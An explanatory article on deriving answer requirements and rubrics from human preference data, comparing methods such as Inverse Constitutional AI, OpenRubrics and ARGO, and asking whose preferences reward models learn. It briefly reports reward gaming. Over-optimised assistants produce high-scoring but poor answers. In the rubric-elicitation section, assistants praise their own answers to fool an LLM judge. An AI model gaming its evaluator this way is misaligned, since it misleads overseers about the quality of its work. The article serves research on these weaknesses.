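# Deriving answer requirements from user preferences, and whose preferences reward models learn

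## What are answer requirements, and how does a reward model learn from preferences?

An answer requirement is a sentence stating something that a good answer from an AI assistant must do or avoid, such as "give the dose in milligrams" or "never cite a source that does not exist." Developers can write these requirements themselves or derive them from records of which answers people chose. They already have many such records because they use them to build reward models. A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and the assistant then trains on those scores. The same choices can therefore be turned into either a score or a list of requirements. Much of the subject concerns what each form keeps and loses, and whose choices were used.

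### From choices to scores

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two candidate answers, and a record of which answer a person chose. In *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen answer explains that air molecules scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The rejected answer says the cause is light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The person who chose, called the rater, did not have to write a better answer or give a reason. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* that this is appealing because judging is far easier than generating, and people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

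Developers ask for preferences in different ways. Some products offer only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, public comparison sites may allow a tie, and Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer at least slightly. Nearly all developers then reduce the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards any record of how strong the preference was.

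The records are also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, reports that raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. People also don't always repeat their own choices. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases.

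A formula for turning choices into scores therefore has to leave room for chance. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose each answer has some positive strength, and the chance that answer a beats answer b is a's share of the two strengths added together. Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, and the share becomes:

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(a) - r(b))))

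Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it, and a score of 4 means nothing on its own.

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number. They run both answers of a pair through it and compute a loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce:

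loss = -log P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and about 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, and the correction to the model's parameters is larger in the second case. Over the whole dataset, these corrections raise the scores of chosen answers and lower those of rejected ones. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, across about 33,000 prompts. In a test that split the raters into five groups, the resulting reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of raters left out. The raters agreed with one another at a similar rate, so the models could hardly have done much better.

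The scores then train the assistant. In reinforcement learning, the assistant produces an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so that the quantity to maximise is roughly:

average reward - β × (distance from the starting model)

Here β sets how heavily drift is penalised, and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The penalty is needed because an assistant under heavy optimisation can produce answers that score well but aren't good. A simpler method, rejection sampling, avoids this loop. The assistant produces perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the developer trains it further on the one the reward model scores highest. In both methods, the raters' choices affect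 the assistant only through the reward model's score.

Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Its most doubtful assumption here is that each answer has one score that holds for every rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a choice but does not reach the reward model. Hidden context can include the rater's income or the question the rater was answering. One of Anthropic's public datasets mixes choices of the more helpful answer with choices of the more harmless one, and a reward model trained on the mixture receives no label to distinguish them. The model still has to produce a single ranking, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this ranking follows a voting rule, the Borda count, rather than the average benefit to the raters.

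### Requirements, rubrics and judges

Requirements describe in words what makes an answer good, which the score leaves implicit. Papers also call them criteria or principles. A rubric is a set of requirements for scoring answers to one prompt or across a domain such as medicine. A constitution is a short list of general requirements meant to apply across many prompts. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022.

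In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that a rubric's criteria must be written in natural language, have explicit relations to one another, divide into independent units, and be specific enough for a judge to check each one separately and repeatably. The last condition is the hardest to meet. "Is helpful" fails it because two readers may reasonably disagree, while "names the cause" comes much closer to passing. Some rubrics rate several dimensions of quality on a scale, while others consist entirely of yes-or-no questions.

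The checking usually falls to an LLM judge, a language model that receives the prompt, the answer and the requirements, and returns a verdict. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the verdicts into a score with a weighted sum:

score = (weights of the requirements met) / (weights of all requirements)

They give a requirement a weight of 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. A pitfall names an error and has a weight of 0.9, which an answer earns by avoiding that error.

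An illustrative rubric for the earlier question about the sky could have five requirements. The answer must explain that air scatters sunlight (essential, 1.0). It should add that blue light scatters more than the longer wavelengths (important, 0.7) and keep to one sentence (important, 0.7). It may use the term Rayleigh scattering (optional, 0.3), and it must avoid false statements (pitfall, 0.9). The weights add up to 3.6. The chosen answer meets every requirement and scores 1. The rejected answer only keeps to one sentence and avoids false statements, so it scores 1.6/3.6, or 0.44.

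That mark is too high for an answer that explains nothing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats this as a general weakness of weighted sums. An answer that misses a critical requirement can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones, and an assistant may learn to do this in training. One remedy is to group certain requirements so that an answer earns their weight only if it meets all of them.

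Penalties can also be scored as negative points. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, assigns each requirement between -10 and +10 points. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), the score is the sum of the points for everything the answer does, good and bad, divided by the largest possible positive total, then limited to the range 0 to 1. An answer that earns 12 of 20 positive points but contains an error worth -8 scores 0.2.

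How much each requirement counts depends on the judge as well as the weights in the rubric. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that when a judge returns graded scores, the gap between a met and an unmet requirement can be wider for one requirement than for another, so that equal weights still give unequal influence. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares five judges in rubric-based training on medical and scientific questions, and finds that changing only the judge substantially changes the quality of the trained model.

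A judge can also rate an answer without the arithmetic. Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge the whole rubric, including its importance labels, and had it return a single rating from 1 to 10. This method gave the strongest results overall in their tests, but while a reader can still see the rubric, they can no longer see how the judge weighed its items.

### Why derive requirements from data

Writing requirements by hand is expensive. Chen and colleagues cite HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, nearly ten for each conversation. A short generic list costs far less, but when Gunjal and colleagues applied one to every prompt, the model they trained did worse than one trained with requirements written for each prompt, because the generic list missed what the particular question needed.

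Experts may not be needed to write the rubrics. In one of the same group's experiments, a model trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8% on held-out HealthBench conversations, and one trained with rubrics that a language model wrote while consulting reference answers scored 35.9%. The score was 32.0% when the language model wrote rubrics without reference answers, and 23.9% when training used only a judge's plain rating, with no rubric or reference answer. The trained models were small, and HealthBench grades by rubric, which presumably favors models trained on rubrics. The gains were much smaller on multiple-choice science questions. Still, the drop without reference answers suggests that a language model writes better requirements when it has some evidence of what a good answer contains.

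Preference pairs are a plentiful source of such evidence. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) observes that developers check hand-designed rubrics against only a small set of human preferences, whereas reward models train on millions of judgments. People also choose answers for reasons they never state in the prompt and might not think of if asked for a list. Extraction methods try to recover those reasons, typically by having a language model describe how chosen answers differ from rejected ones.

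The list of requirements is useful even if a reward model already captures the choices, because the model captures them in a form nobody can read. It gives a single number, which Lambert says combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste with the rater's culture and the design of the screen on which the rater clicked. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) makes the same criticism of an LLM judge that works without a rubric.

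Sodhi and colleagues took a reward model trained on people's judgments of web page designs and searched for the rubric that best reproduced its scores. The rubric put most weight on content, layout and typography, and less on whether the page worked. In one comparison, the reward model gave the higher score to a better-looking page with broken buttons. A developer who saw only the two scores would know which page won but not why. With the rubric, they can see that the model gives too little weight to function, and can add a separate check for working buttons or collect different data. Sodhi and colleagues call such a rubric an "auditable spec" for what training rewards, but they do not know how reliably deleting a requirement from it would remove the matching behaviour from the assistant.

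A reward model can also combine a list of requirements with a fitted score. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has a language model propose requirements from people's choices, then fits a weight for each requirement to the same choices, using a formula of the same form as Bradley-Terry. The resulting model still predicts choices, and a reader can see which requirement affected the prediction.

### Four groups that "the users" can mean

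Research on preference data often speaks of what users want. The word can cover four groups whose interests differ.

Raters are the people whose choices enter the data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters through Upwork and Scale AI. They judged answers to other people's prompts but could not see the situations those people were writing in.

Users of the product write the prompts and read the answers. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish the businesses that buy access to a model from the end users those businesses serve. A business may want its end users to spend as much time as possible on its platform, even if they don't want to.

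The affected population is everyone the answers affect, including people who never use the product. Examples are a patient whose doctor consulted an assistant and a tenant whose landlord used one to draft the eviction letter.

The developer's own staff and experts shape the data by guiding the raters. At OpenAI, researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. Lambert notes that such instructions normally stay inside the company, so outsiders cannot check whether the finished assistant reflects them.

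The groups can overlap. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, so the raters were users. But a claim about one group needs further evidence before it can be applied to another. Ouyang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their raters, their customers or they themselves are the right source of preferences.

### An example: advice on college

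The following example is adapted from a hypothetical case by Siththaranjan and colleagues. In their version, a company trains an assistant for high school students on feedback from its customers. Most of these customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

Suppose a student asks an assistant for help choosing where to apply to college. Answer A includes financial aid, while answer B leaves it out and gives more space to campus life. A hundred student raters compare the answers. The 80 who don't need aid choose B, and the 20 who need it choose A. The developer receives 80 choices for B and 20 for A, with no record of who needed aid or how much the difference mattered to each rater.

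## How are written requirements extracted from preference data?

The developer in the college example has a hundred choices but no record of the reasons for them, so any method of turning them into requirements involves guessing. A language model can easily generate guesses, but deciding which ones to keep is harder. The raters who picked B may have liked reading about campus life, or a warmer tone, or shorter paragraphs.

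### A short constitution for a whole dataset

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat extraction as a kind of compression. In Constitutional AI, a developer writes a constitution and a language model uses it to choose between answers. The inverse problem starts from the choices and looks for a constitution that would lead a language model to make the same ones:

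find the constitution c that maximises agreement(raters' choices, judge's choices given c), where c has at most n principles

Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the judge, reading the constitution, picks the answer that the rater picked. Nobody can try every possible constitution, so Findeis and colleagues build one in five steps:

1. A language model sees one pair and the rater's choice, and proposes several principles that would explain it. Each is an instruction such as "select the more polite output". By default the model does this under two different prompts, since the wording of the prompt affects what sort of principle it proposes.
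2. The same idea turns up many times in different words. The algorithm converts every principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups the neighbours into clusters.
3. It keeps one principle from each cluster, picked at random.
4. A language model goes back over the pairs with the surviving principles. For each principle it votes for the first answer, votes for the second, or marks the principle as not relevant. The algorithm compares these votes with the raters' choices.
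5. It discards principles that don't help to predict the choices, along with any that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs (the default threshold). It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n, usually five.

Suppose one candidate in the college example is "select the answer that says more about campus life". It produces a vote for B in all 100 records. Of these votes, 80 are correct and 20 are incorrect, so its net score is 60. "Select the answer that covers financial aid" scores -60 and is discarded. The constitution then states the majority's choice as a rule and doesn't show that a fifth of the raters chose the opposite.

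Ranking by net votes also favours broad principles over accurate ones. Findeis and colleagues tested a list of suspicious-looking principles on PRISM, a dataset of choices by people from many countries. The principle of selecting the overly long answer was relevant to 96.9% of pairs and correct on 57.7% of those. The principle of selecting the answer with a numbered list was relevant to only 17.7% of pairs but correct on 71.6% of those. For every 100 pairs, the length principle would gain about 15 net votes and the list principle about 8. The relevance threshold would exclude a principle that was relevant to only 5% of pairs, even if it was correct on all of them. The threshold is there to remove principles that fit a handful of pairs by accident, but it also removes requirements that matter only in rare situations.

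The testing step matters most. When Findeis and colleagues replaced testing and filtering with a random draw from the clusters, agreement fell on every dataset they tried, in one case from 87% to 52%, barely better than guessing. Removing duplicates mattered less, and keeping them sometimes helped. The researchers suspect that repeating a principle makes a judge more likely to follow it when it conflicts with how the judge would otherwise choose.

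The default of five principles comes from tests on an artificial dataset built on three hidden rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. Agreement improved as the constitution grew from one principle to five, then levelled off. Five worked better than three because the algorithm doesn't always find each hidden rule on its first try.

Extracting requirements this way takes little data. The artificial dataset had 30 pairs, the main test on human choices used 65 pairs to write each constitution, and two constitutions for individual users drew on 9 and 12 choices. Rerunning the main experiments would cost about $52 in language model fees.

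### A rubric for each prompt

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) extract a separate rubric for each prompt, because five principles for a whole dataset can't include requirements specific to one question, such as mentioning scattering when explaining why the sky is blue. They then use these rubrics to train a model that writes rubrics for new prompts.

A language model receives a prompt and its answers, ranked by preference, often just one chosen and one rejected. It then writes hard rules, which restate explicit demands in the prompt such as "keep to one sentence", and principles, which describe less obvious qualities such as sound reasoning. Liu and colleagues call this contrastive rubric generation. The rejected answer is meant to make the model look for differences, because a model asked only what makes a good answer tends to list qualities that both answers share.

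The same language model then judges the pair again using the rubric. If its verdict doesn't match the recorded choice, Liu and colleagues discard the rubric. For a longer ranking, they keep the rubric only if it predicts at least half of the pairs correctly, and they keep only the correctly predicted pairs. For example, four ranked answers make six pairs, so if a rubric predicts four of them correctly, they keep the rubric and those four pairs.

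This is a weak test when there are only two answers. A judge that ignored the rubric and guessed would pass half of all bad rubrics, and one that already favoured the chosen answer would pass nearly all of them.

The test is also applied to each record separately. If the developer in the college example entered every rater's choice as a separate record, a rubric requiring financial aid information would pass for a rater who picked A, and one requiring more on campus life would pass for a rater who picked B, because each correctly predicts that rater's choice. The dataset would then hold contradictory rubrics for one prompt, in a ratio of about four to one, and a model trained on them would presumably learn to write the majority's version most of the time.

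Liu and colleagues train two models on the remaining data. The rubric generator learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and a judge learns to predict which answer was preferred from the prompt, both answers and the rubric. For a new prompt, the generator writes the rubric before the judge compares any answers. A developer can store and reuse that rubric, but it is only a prediction of people's preferences, since nobody has expressed any about the new prompt.

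Not all the choices behind the training data come from people. For science and medical prompts, Liu and colleagues generated answers with several open models and used existing reward models to pick the best and worst. For prompts with checkable instructions, they labeled an answer as chosen if it passed every automatic check. Rubrics extracted from these pairs describe what a reward model scores highly or what a checking program accepts.

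Many of the rubrics are also longer than they need to be. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), a different group, report that most examples in the OpenRubrics data have at least seven requirements. Deleting some of the requirements at random and retraining the reward model changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Their own method adds a step before writing the rubric. A language model picks the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as safety or logical consistency, and assesses each answer on them, quoting the passage that supports each assessment. Another model then writes a short rubric from the differences. The check against the recorded choice stays the same. They trained their rubric generator on 3,000 examples, whereas the OpenRubrics collection has about 35,600.

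### Reducing many rubrics to a small set

Rubrics for single prompts can also be used to build a general list. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Auto-Rubric, which starts with one pair of answers at a time, much as OpenRubrics does. But if a rubric fails to predict which answer was preferred, the language model revises it and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

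The resulting pool has many overlapping requirements. Xie and colleagues choose a small set from it by maximising the coding rate, a measure of how much different information a set of embeddings contains:

coding rate = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε² × number of requirements))

E holds the embeddings of the requirements, I is the identity matrix, and ε sets how finely the measure separates similar meanings. The determinant, det, works like a volume. Embeddings that point in different directions span a large volume, and near-copies add little to it.

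With embeddings of length 1 and ε² set to 0.5, a single requirement has a coding rate of 0.55. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.55, while adding an unrelated requirement raises it to 0.69. The algorithm keeps adding whichever requirement raises the rate most and stops when the gain becomes too small. It then takes another batch of pairs and repeats until the set stops changing, which happened after 70 pairs in the main experiments. A final step sorts the requirements under five broad headings, each with concrete checks.

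None of this requires training a model, which is an advantage, but the selection step doesn't use the raters' choices. Each requirement has helped to explain the pair it came from, but it is then selected for how much it differs from the other requirements. A requirement that reflects one rater's odd taste is likely to differ greatly from the others, so the coding rate might favour it. Inverse Constitutional AI would test that requirement against the rest of the pairs and probably discard it.

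Xie and colleagues say that Inverse Constitutional AI "often lacks verification", which seems to conflict with its fourth step. Their own verification comes earlier and covers less. They also measure each finished requirement on held-out pairs, recording its coverage (how often it favours one answer), how often that choice is correct, and how much accuracy falls without the requirement. They don't use these measurements to choose the final list.

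### Explaining a reward model instead of the raters

A developer who has already trained a reward model may care more about what that model rewards than about the choices behind it. The rubric for web pages that Sodhi and colleagues extracted came from a method they call ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. It searches for a rubric that makes an LLM judge as confident as the reward model on each pair:

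find the rubric that minimises the average of KL(reward model's probability, judge's probability given the rubric)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that keeps an assistant close to its starting model in reinforcement learning. For one pair, if the reward model gives the first answer probability p and the judge gives it probability q, then

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 - p) log((1 - p)/(1 - q))

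A reward model that fitted the college choices exactly would give B a probability of 0.8. A rubric that left the judge undecided, at 0.5, would incur a penalty of 0.19. One that raised the judge's probability for B to 0.95 would incur a penalty of 0.14, even though the judge would pick the "right" answer. Only a rubric that brought the probability to 0.8 would incur no penalty. Inverse Constitutional AI counts each choice as right or wrong, so it would not distinguish a judge that was 80% sure from one that was 95% sure.

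ARGO searches by reinforcement learning, in a loop of four steps:

1. A language model, called the policy, writes a batch of candidate rubrics. It can use any criteria and any scoring scheme.
2. A fixed judge applies each rubric to the training pairs. The closer its probabilities are to the reward model's, the higher the rubric's score.
3. An update makes the policy more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
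4. The system rewrites the policy's instructions to reflect which attempts worked and which didn't, and the loop starts again.

The procedure resembles training an assistant, except that the output is a rubric instead of an answer, and the reward is the rubric's agreement with the reward model.

The rubrics changed over one run of about 1,000 steps. In the first 200 steps, they relied on caps and overrides, such as limiting the whole score to 3 if the answer invented a citation. Between steps 200 and 600, they assigned percentages, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules and let the judge decide how to weigh the criteria.

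Agreement on held-out pairs improved as the rubrics became simpler, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single overall rating worked better than adding up separate verdicts. This is a problem for anyone who wants to audit a reward model, because the rubrics that predict preferences best also show the least about how the criteria trade off.

ARGO can also learn rubrics from users' raw choices. When Sodhi and colleagues tried this on one group of chat users, the rubrics were about 64% accurate on held-out pairs, compared with 76% for rubrics learned from the reward model. They think the reward model smooths over noise in people's choices. It may also smooth over real disagreement, and a rubric fitted to the model will reproduce any mistake the model made in learning from people. That is desirable in an audit, because the model's scores train the assistant, but it makes the rubric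 less direct evidence of what users want.

ARGO is also limited by learning one rubric per domain. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too coarse when a domain covers both sales reports and legal documents, and they suggest adding a part that depends on the prompt.

### Finding the differences before looking at the choices

The methods so far ask a language model to explain a choice it can see, or to imitate a reward model that has learned from such choices. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called WIMHF, which first identifies how the answers in a dataset differ, without using the choices. It then finds which differences are associated with being chosen.

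A dataset can only reveal preferences about things that vary between answers. If both answers in every pair covered financial aid, the choices couldn't show whether students wanted it. Movva and colleagues call the differences in the data "measurable preferences" and those that predict the choices "expressed preferences". A developer can examine the measurable preferences before paying raters, and generate more varied answers if something important never changes.

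The method first computes an embedding of each answer and subtracts one from the other. The result is 1,536 numbers that describe the difference but that a reader can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct those numbers from a much shorter list of features, only a few of which may be active for any pair. Movva and colleagues use 32 features per dataset, with about four active at a time. Because the features are so limited, the network tends to learn differences that recur across many pairs, such as the use of emojis. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does.

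To name each feature, a language model looks at five pairs in which the feature has a high value and describes what separates the answers. Another language model, given only that description, chooses which answer fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. If its choices don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, Movva and colleagues discard the feature. On average across seven datasets, about 20 of the 32 features passed this test. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarising data, only about 5 passed.

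The choices enter at the last stage, in a logistic regression for each feature:

P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, using the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with an answer being chosen when both answers are equally long. Raters often prefer longer answers, and longer answers tend to have more headings, so without the length term, a feature such as headings would look popular even if raters cared only about length.

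Movva and colleagues also express each effect as a change in win rate, the share of comparisons an answer wins. On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, answers with headings, lists and bold type have a win rate 19 percentage points higher at equal length.

A coefficient has to be interpreted before it can become a requirement. In one dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that the topic was mostly irrelevant to what people had asked, so a requirement to stay on the subject would be better than one against mentioning sustainability. They treat the descriptions as a starting point for this kind of reading.

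WIMHF also cannot detect whether raters prefer correct answers, although it can detect a preference for confident ones. Embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues first removed questions with objective answers, such as maths and coding problems. WIMHF finds narrower patterns than Inverse Constitutional AI, which tends to produce broad principles, and more of WIMHF's features were statistically significant when Movva and colleagues compared the two.

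### Learned weights and rubrics that change during training

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, build something between a list of requirements and a reward model. They keep one bank of requirements for all prompts, learn a weight for each, and train a selector that picks the relevant ones from the prompt. An LLM judge compares the two answers on each requirement, and the results add up to a margin:

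F = sum of (relevance to the prompt × weight × judge's verdict)

Training minimises log(1 + exp(-F)), which is the reward-model loss from the Bradley-Terry formula with F in place of the difference between two scores. After each round, a language model takes the pairs that the method still gets wrong or barely gets right, writes a plausible but worse rival to each chosen answer, and proposes requirements that would tell the two apart. A pruning step then removes requirements that are redundant or rarely useful. The finished system applies six requirements per prompt, and a developer can see how much each contributed. No rater checks that the invented rivals are worse, so some of the final requirements depend on the language model's judgement.

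Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add requirements while an assistant is training, because some faults appear only then. Assistants trained on rubrics have learned to praise their own answers as the most relevant advice, which can fool the judge into agreeing. At each training step, a language model compares answers from the current assistant with answers from an earlier version and turns differences that the existing rubric misses into new weighted requirements, about eight per prompt. These count towards the reward immediately. Assuming that a true rubric would contain the added requirements, Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the requirements still missing. No person chooses between the answers, so the method again depends on the language model's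 judgment of which differences are improvements.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it explains | Scope of the requirements | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Raw choices | General, usually five principles | 65 pairs in the main human test, 9 or 12 for one user |
| OpenRubrics | Choices, some made by reward models or automatic checks | Per prompt | About 35,600 examples |
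| Auto-Rubric | Raw choices by people or a language model | General, under five headings | 70 pairs |
| ARGO | A reward model | One rubric per domain | A trained reward model, plus far fewer pairs than it was trained on |
| WIMHF | Raw choices | General within a dataset, up to 32 features | Whole datasets, with thousands of pairs or more |
| Support Vector Rubrics | Raw choices, plus invented rivals | Shared bank, six selected per prompt | About 36,600 examples |
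| Online Rubrics Elicitation | A language model's comparisons | Per prompt | 1,500 general or 1,864 expert prompts with human-written rubrics, no choices |

The amounts of data aren't directly comparable. Seventy pairs can be enough for Auto-Rubric because the judge can already recognize politeness or a factual error, and has usually already learned from a great many human preferences. The pairs only have to show which of these standards the raters applied. A standard that the language model would never propose is much harder to recover, however many pairs the developer collects.

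## How faithful are the extracted requirements, and what do they leave out?

A list of requirements can seem plausible and still misdescribe the choices it was derived from. The usual check is to hold back some preference pairs and have a judge predict the choices from the requirements. The share the judge gets right is the reconstruction accuracy. It can't come close to 100% when people disagree about the same pair. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a list that predicted 70% of their choices would do about as well as another rater.

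A judge can also score well without a list of requirements, because it has already learned a lot about what people like. A reconstruction score therefore means little until the judge's score without the list is subtracted.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the list?

Findeis and colleagues met this problem when they tested Inverse Constitutional AI on AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 answer pairs, each judged by four people. They used the majority's choice for each pair, wrote a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on another 65. GPT-4o agreed with the held-out choices about as often with the constitution as when asked only to pick the better answer. That result can't show whether the constitution was good, because a judge that ignored it would have scored about the same.

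They then reversed every label, so that the "chosen" answer was the one most people had rejected, and extracted new constitutions. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%. The constitutions must have caused these gains, since GPT-4o disagreed with most of the reversed labels without them. The judge must also be able to follow a constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same ones.

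The reversed labels are a weaker test of whether the extracted list captures the raters' finer reasons. A judge that agrees with 27% of the reversed labels agrees with about 73% of the originals, so it could score about 73% on the reversed labels just by switching every choice. A single instruction to pick the less helpful answer might achieve most of that gain. The experiment does show that a judge can follow an extracted list against its own preferences.

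Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, used a different control, an irrelevant constitution with principles such as preferring cats to dogs. On 500 test pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the judge scored 60.65% with a constitution extracted by Inverse Constitutional AI and 56.60% with the irrelevant one. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the extracted constitution's contribution was small and uncertain.

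The extracted constitution helped far more when the answers differed clearly. When Henneking and Beger tested pairs whose AI-assigned ratings were at least two points apart on a five-point scale, it scored 71.2%, compared with 46.95% for the irrelevant constitution. On artificial pairs, in which GPT-4o had rewritten one answer to follow one of five known principles, the scores were 92% and 62.5%. The answers in the harmlessness pairs differ so subtly that people struggle to tell which one the rater chose without the labels.

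Most developers discard the strength of each preference, which is some of the missing information. When Henneking and Beger showed the numerical ratings to the model proposing the principles, accuracy on the rated pairs rose by three points, to 76.8%.

WIMHF is less exposed to the judge's taste because it predicts the choices with a logistic regression on measured features instead of asking a language model which answer is better. Movva and colleagues report its AUC, which is the chance that it gives the first answer a higher probability of winning in a random pair where that answer won than in a random pair where it lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 across seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. Movva and colleagues calculate that the features achieved on average 67% of the reward model's gain over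 guessing.

They also achieved 84% of the gain from the full embeddings, so more of the loss seems to come from the embeddings than from reducing them to a few readable features. These figures cover only subjective questions.

ARGO's accuracy was about 76% with rubrics learned from a reward model and 64% with rubrics learned from raw choices. This comparison raises the question of whose choices a rubric should predict. Sodhi and colleagues do not say whether both percentages measure agreement with the users or with the reward model, so the higher figure could partly reflect a target that is easier to predict. In the college example, a rubric that always picks B would agree with a well-fitted reward model every time but with only 80% of the students.

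If the reward model also smooths over noise, as Sodhi and colleagues suggest, ARGO cannot distinguish that noise from real disagreement. The 20 students who chose A would lower the reward model's confidence in B to 0.8, but that probability would be the same whether those students were careless or had little money.

### A list of principles is not a decision rule

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) divides Inverse Constitutional AI into three roles. The discoverer is the model that proposes principles from the pairs. The annotator applies each principle to each pair and votes for the first answer, the second, or neither if the principle doesn't apply. The executor makes the final choice, and can be either an LLM judge that reads the whole list of principles or a fixed rule that combines the annotator's votes.

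The same list of principles can lead to different decisions depending on the executor that applies it. This is easy to overlook because the list seems to contain the decision already. Suppose a list favours correct answers, short answers and answers with concrete steps. One answer is more correct, while the other is shorter and has more concrete steps. A majority vote picks the second answer. A priority rule, which follows whichever applicable principle has best predicted past choices, might pick the first. An LLM judge could pick either, and a reader couldn't predict which from the list.

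Clifford and colleagues measured how often the result depends on how the executor uses the principles. They tested six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1, on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of LMArena), which gave 18 combinations of model and dataset, and built lists of 30 principles. An LLM judge and a majority vote using the same list picked the same answer 73.4% of the time and differed on about a quarter of the pairs.

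The researchers also tried ICAI+, an improved discovery procedure that tests candidate principles on a small sample, discards the weak ones, and has a language model rewrite the middling ones based on where they succeed and fail. The rewritten principles often include exceptions, such as preferring specific details unless the prompt asks for brevity. The table gives average results on held-out pairs.

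| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, ICAI+ principles | Agreement with LLM judge, original | Agreement with LLM judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority rule | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

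The judge was nearly four points more accurate than the majority vote with the original principles, but only about one point more accurate with the improved ones. Clifford and colleagues infer that the judge had been making up for a poor list, since it could decide which principles mattered, interpret vague wording, and add criteria that the list lacked. If so, part of its accuracy came from preferences that nobody had written down. This fits the results, although even with the improved principles, the judge and the majority vote disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs while being almost equally accurate.

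A developer could write out the missing rule as a decision tree, which checks one principle, then another, until it reaches an answer. Such a tree is easy to follow if it is small, but Clifford and colleagues prove that small trees can't count votes. For an odd number of principles d, a tree that reproduces a majority vote needs at least

2^((d - 1)/2) endpoints.

With 29 principles, that is 16,384, whereas a priority rule needs only 2d + 1, or 59. A tree short enough to read will therefore tend to use a few principles in order and leave out the rest, which may be why the single tree did worst in the table.

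The annotator's votes are uncertain too. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models apply them. When two models both marked a principle as applicable, they favoured the same answer about 72% of the time with the original principles and 73% with those from ICAI+. When a single model applied the original principles twice, its two votes matched 80.5% of the time.

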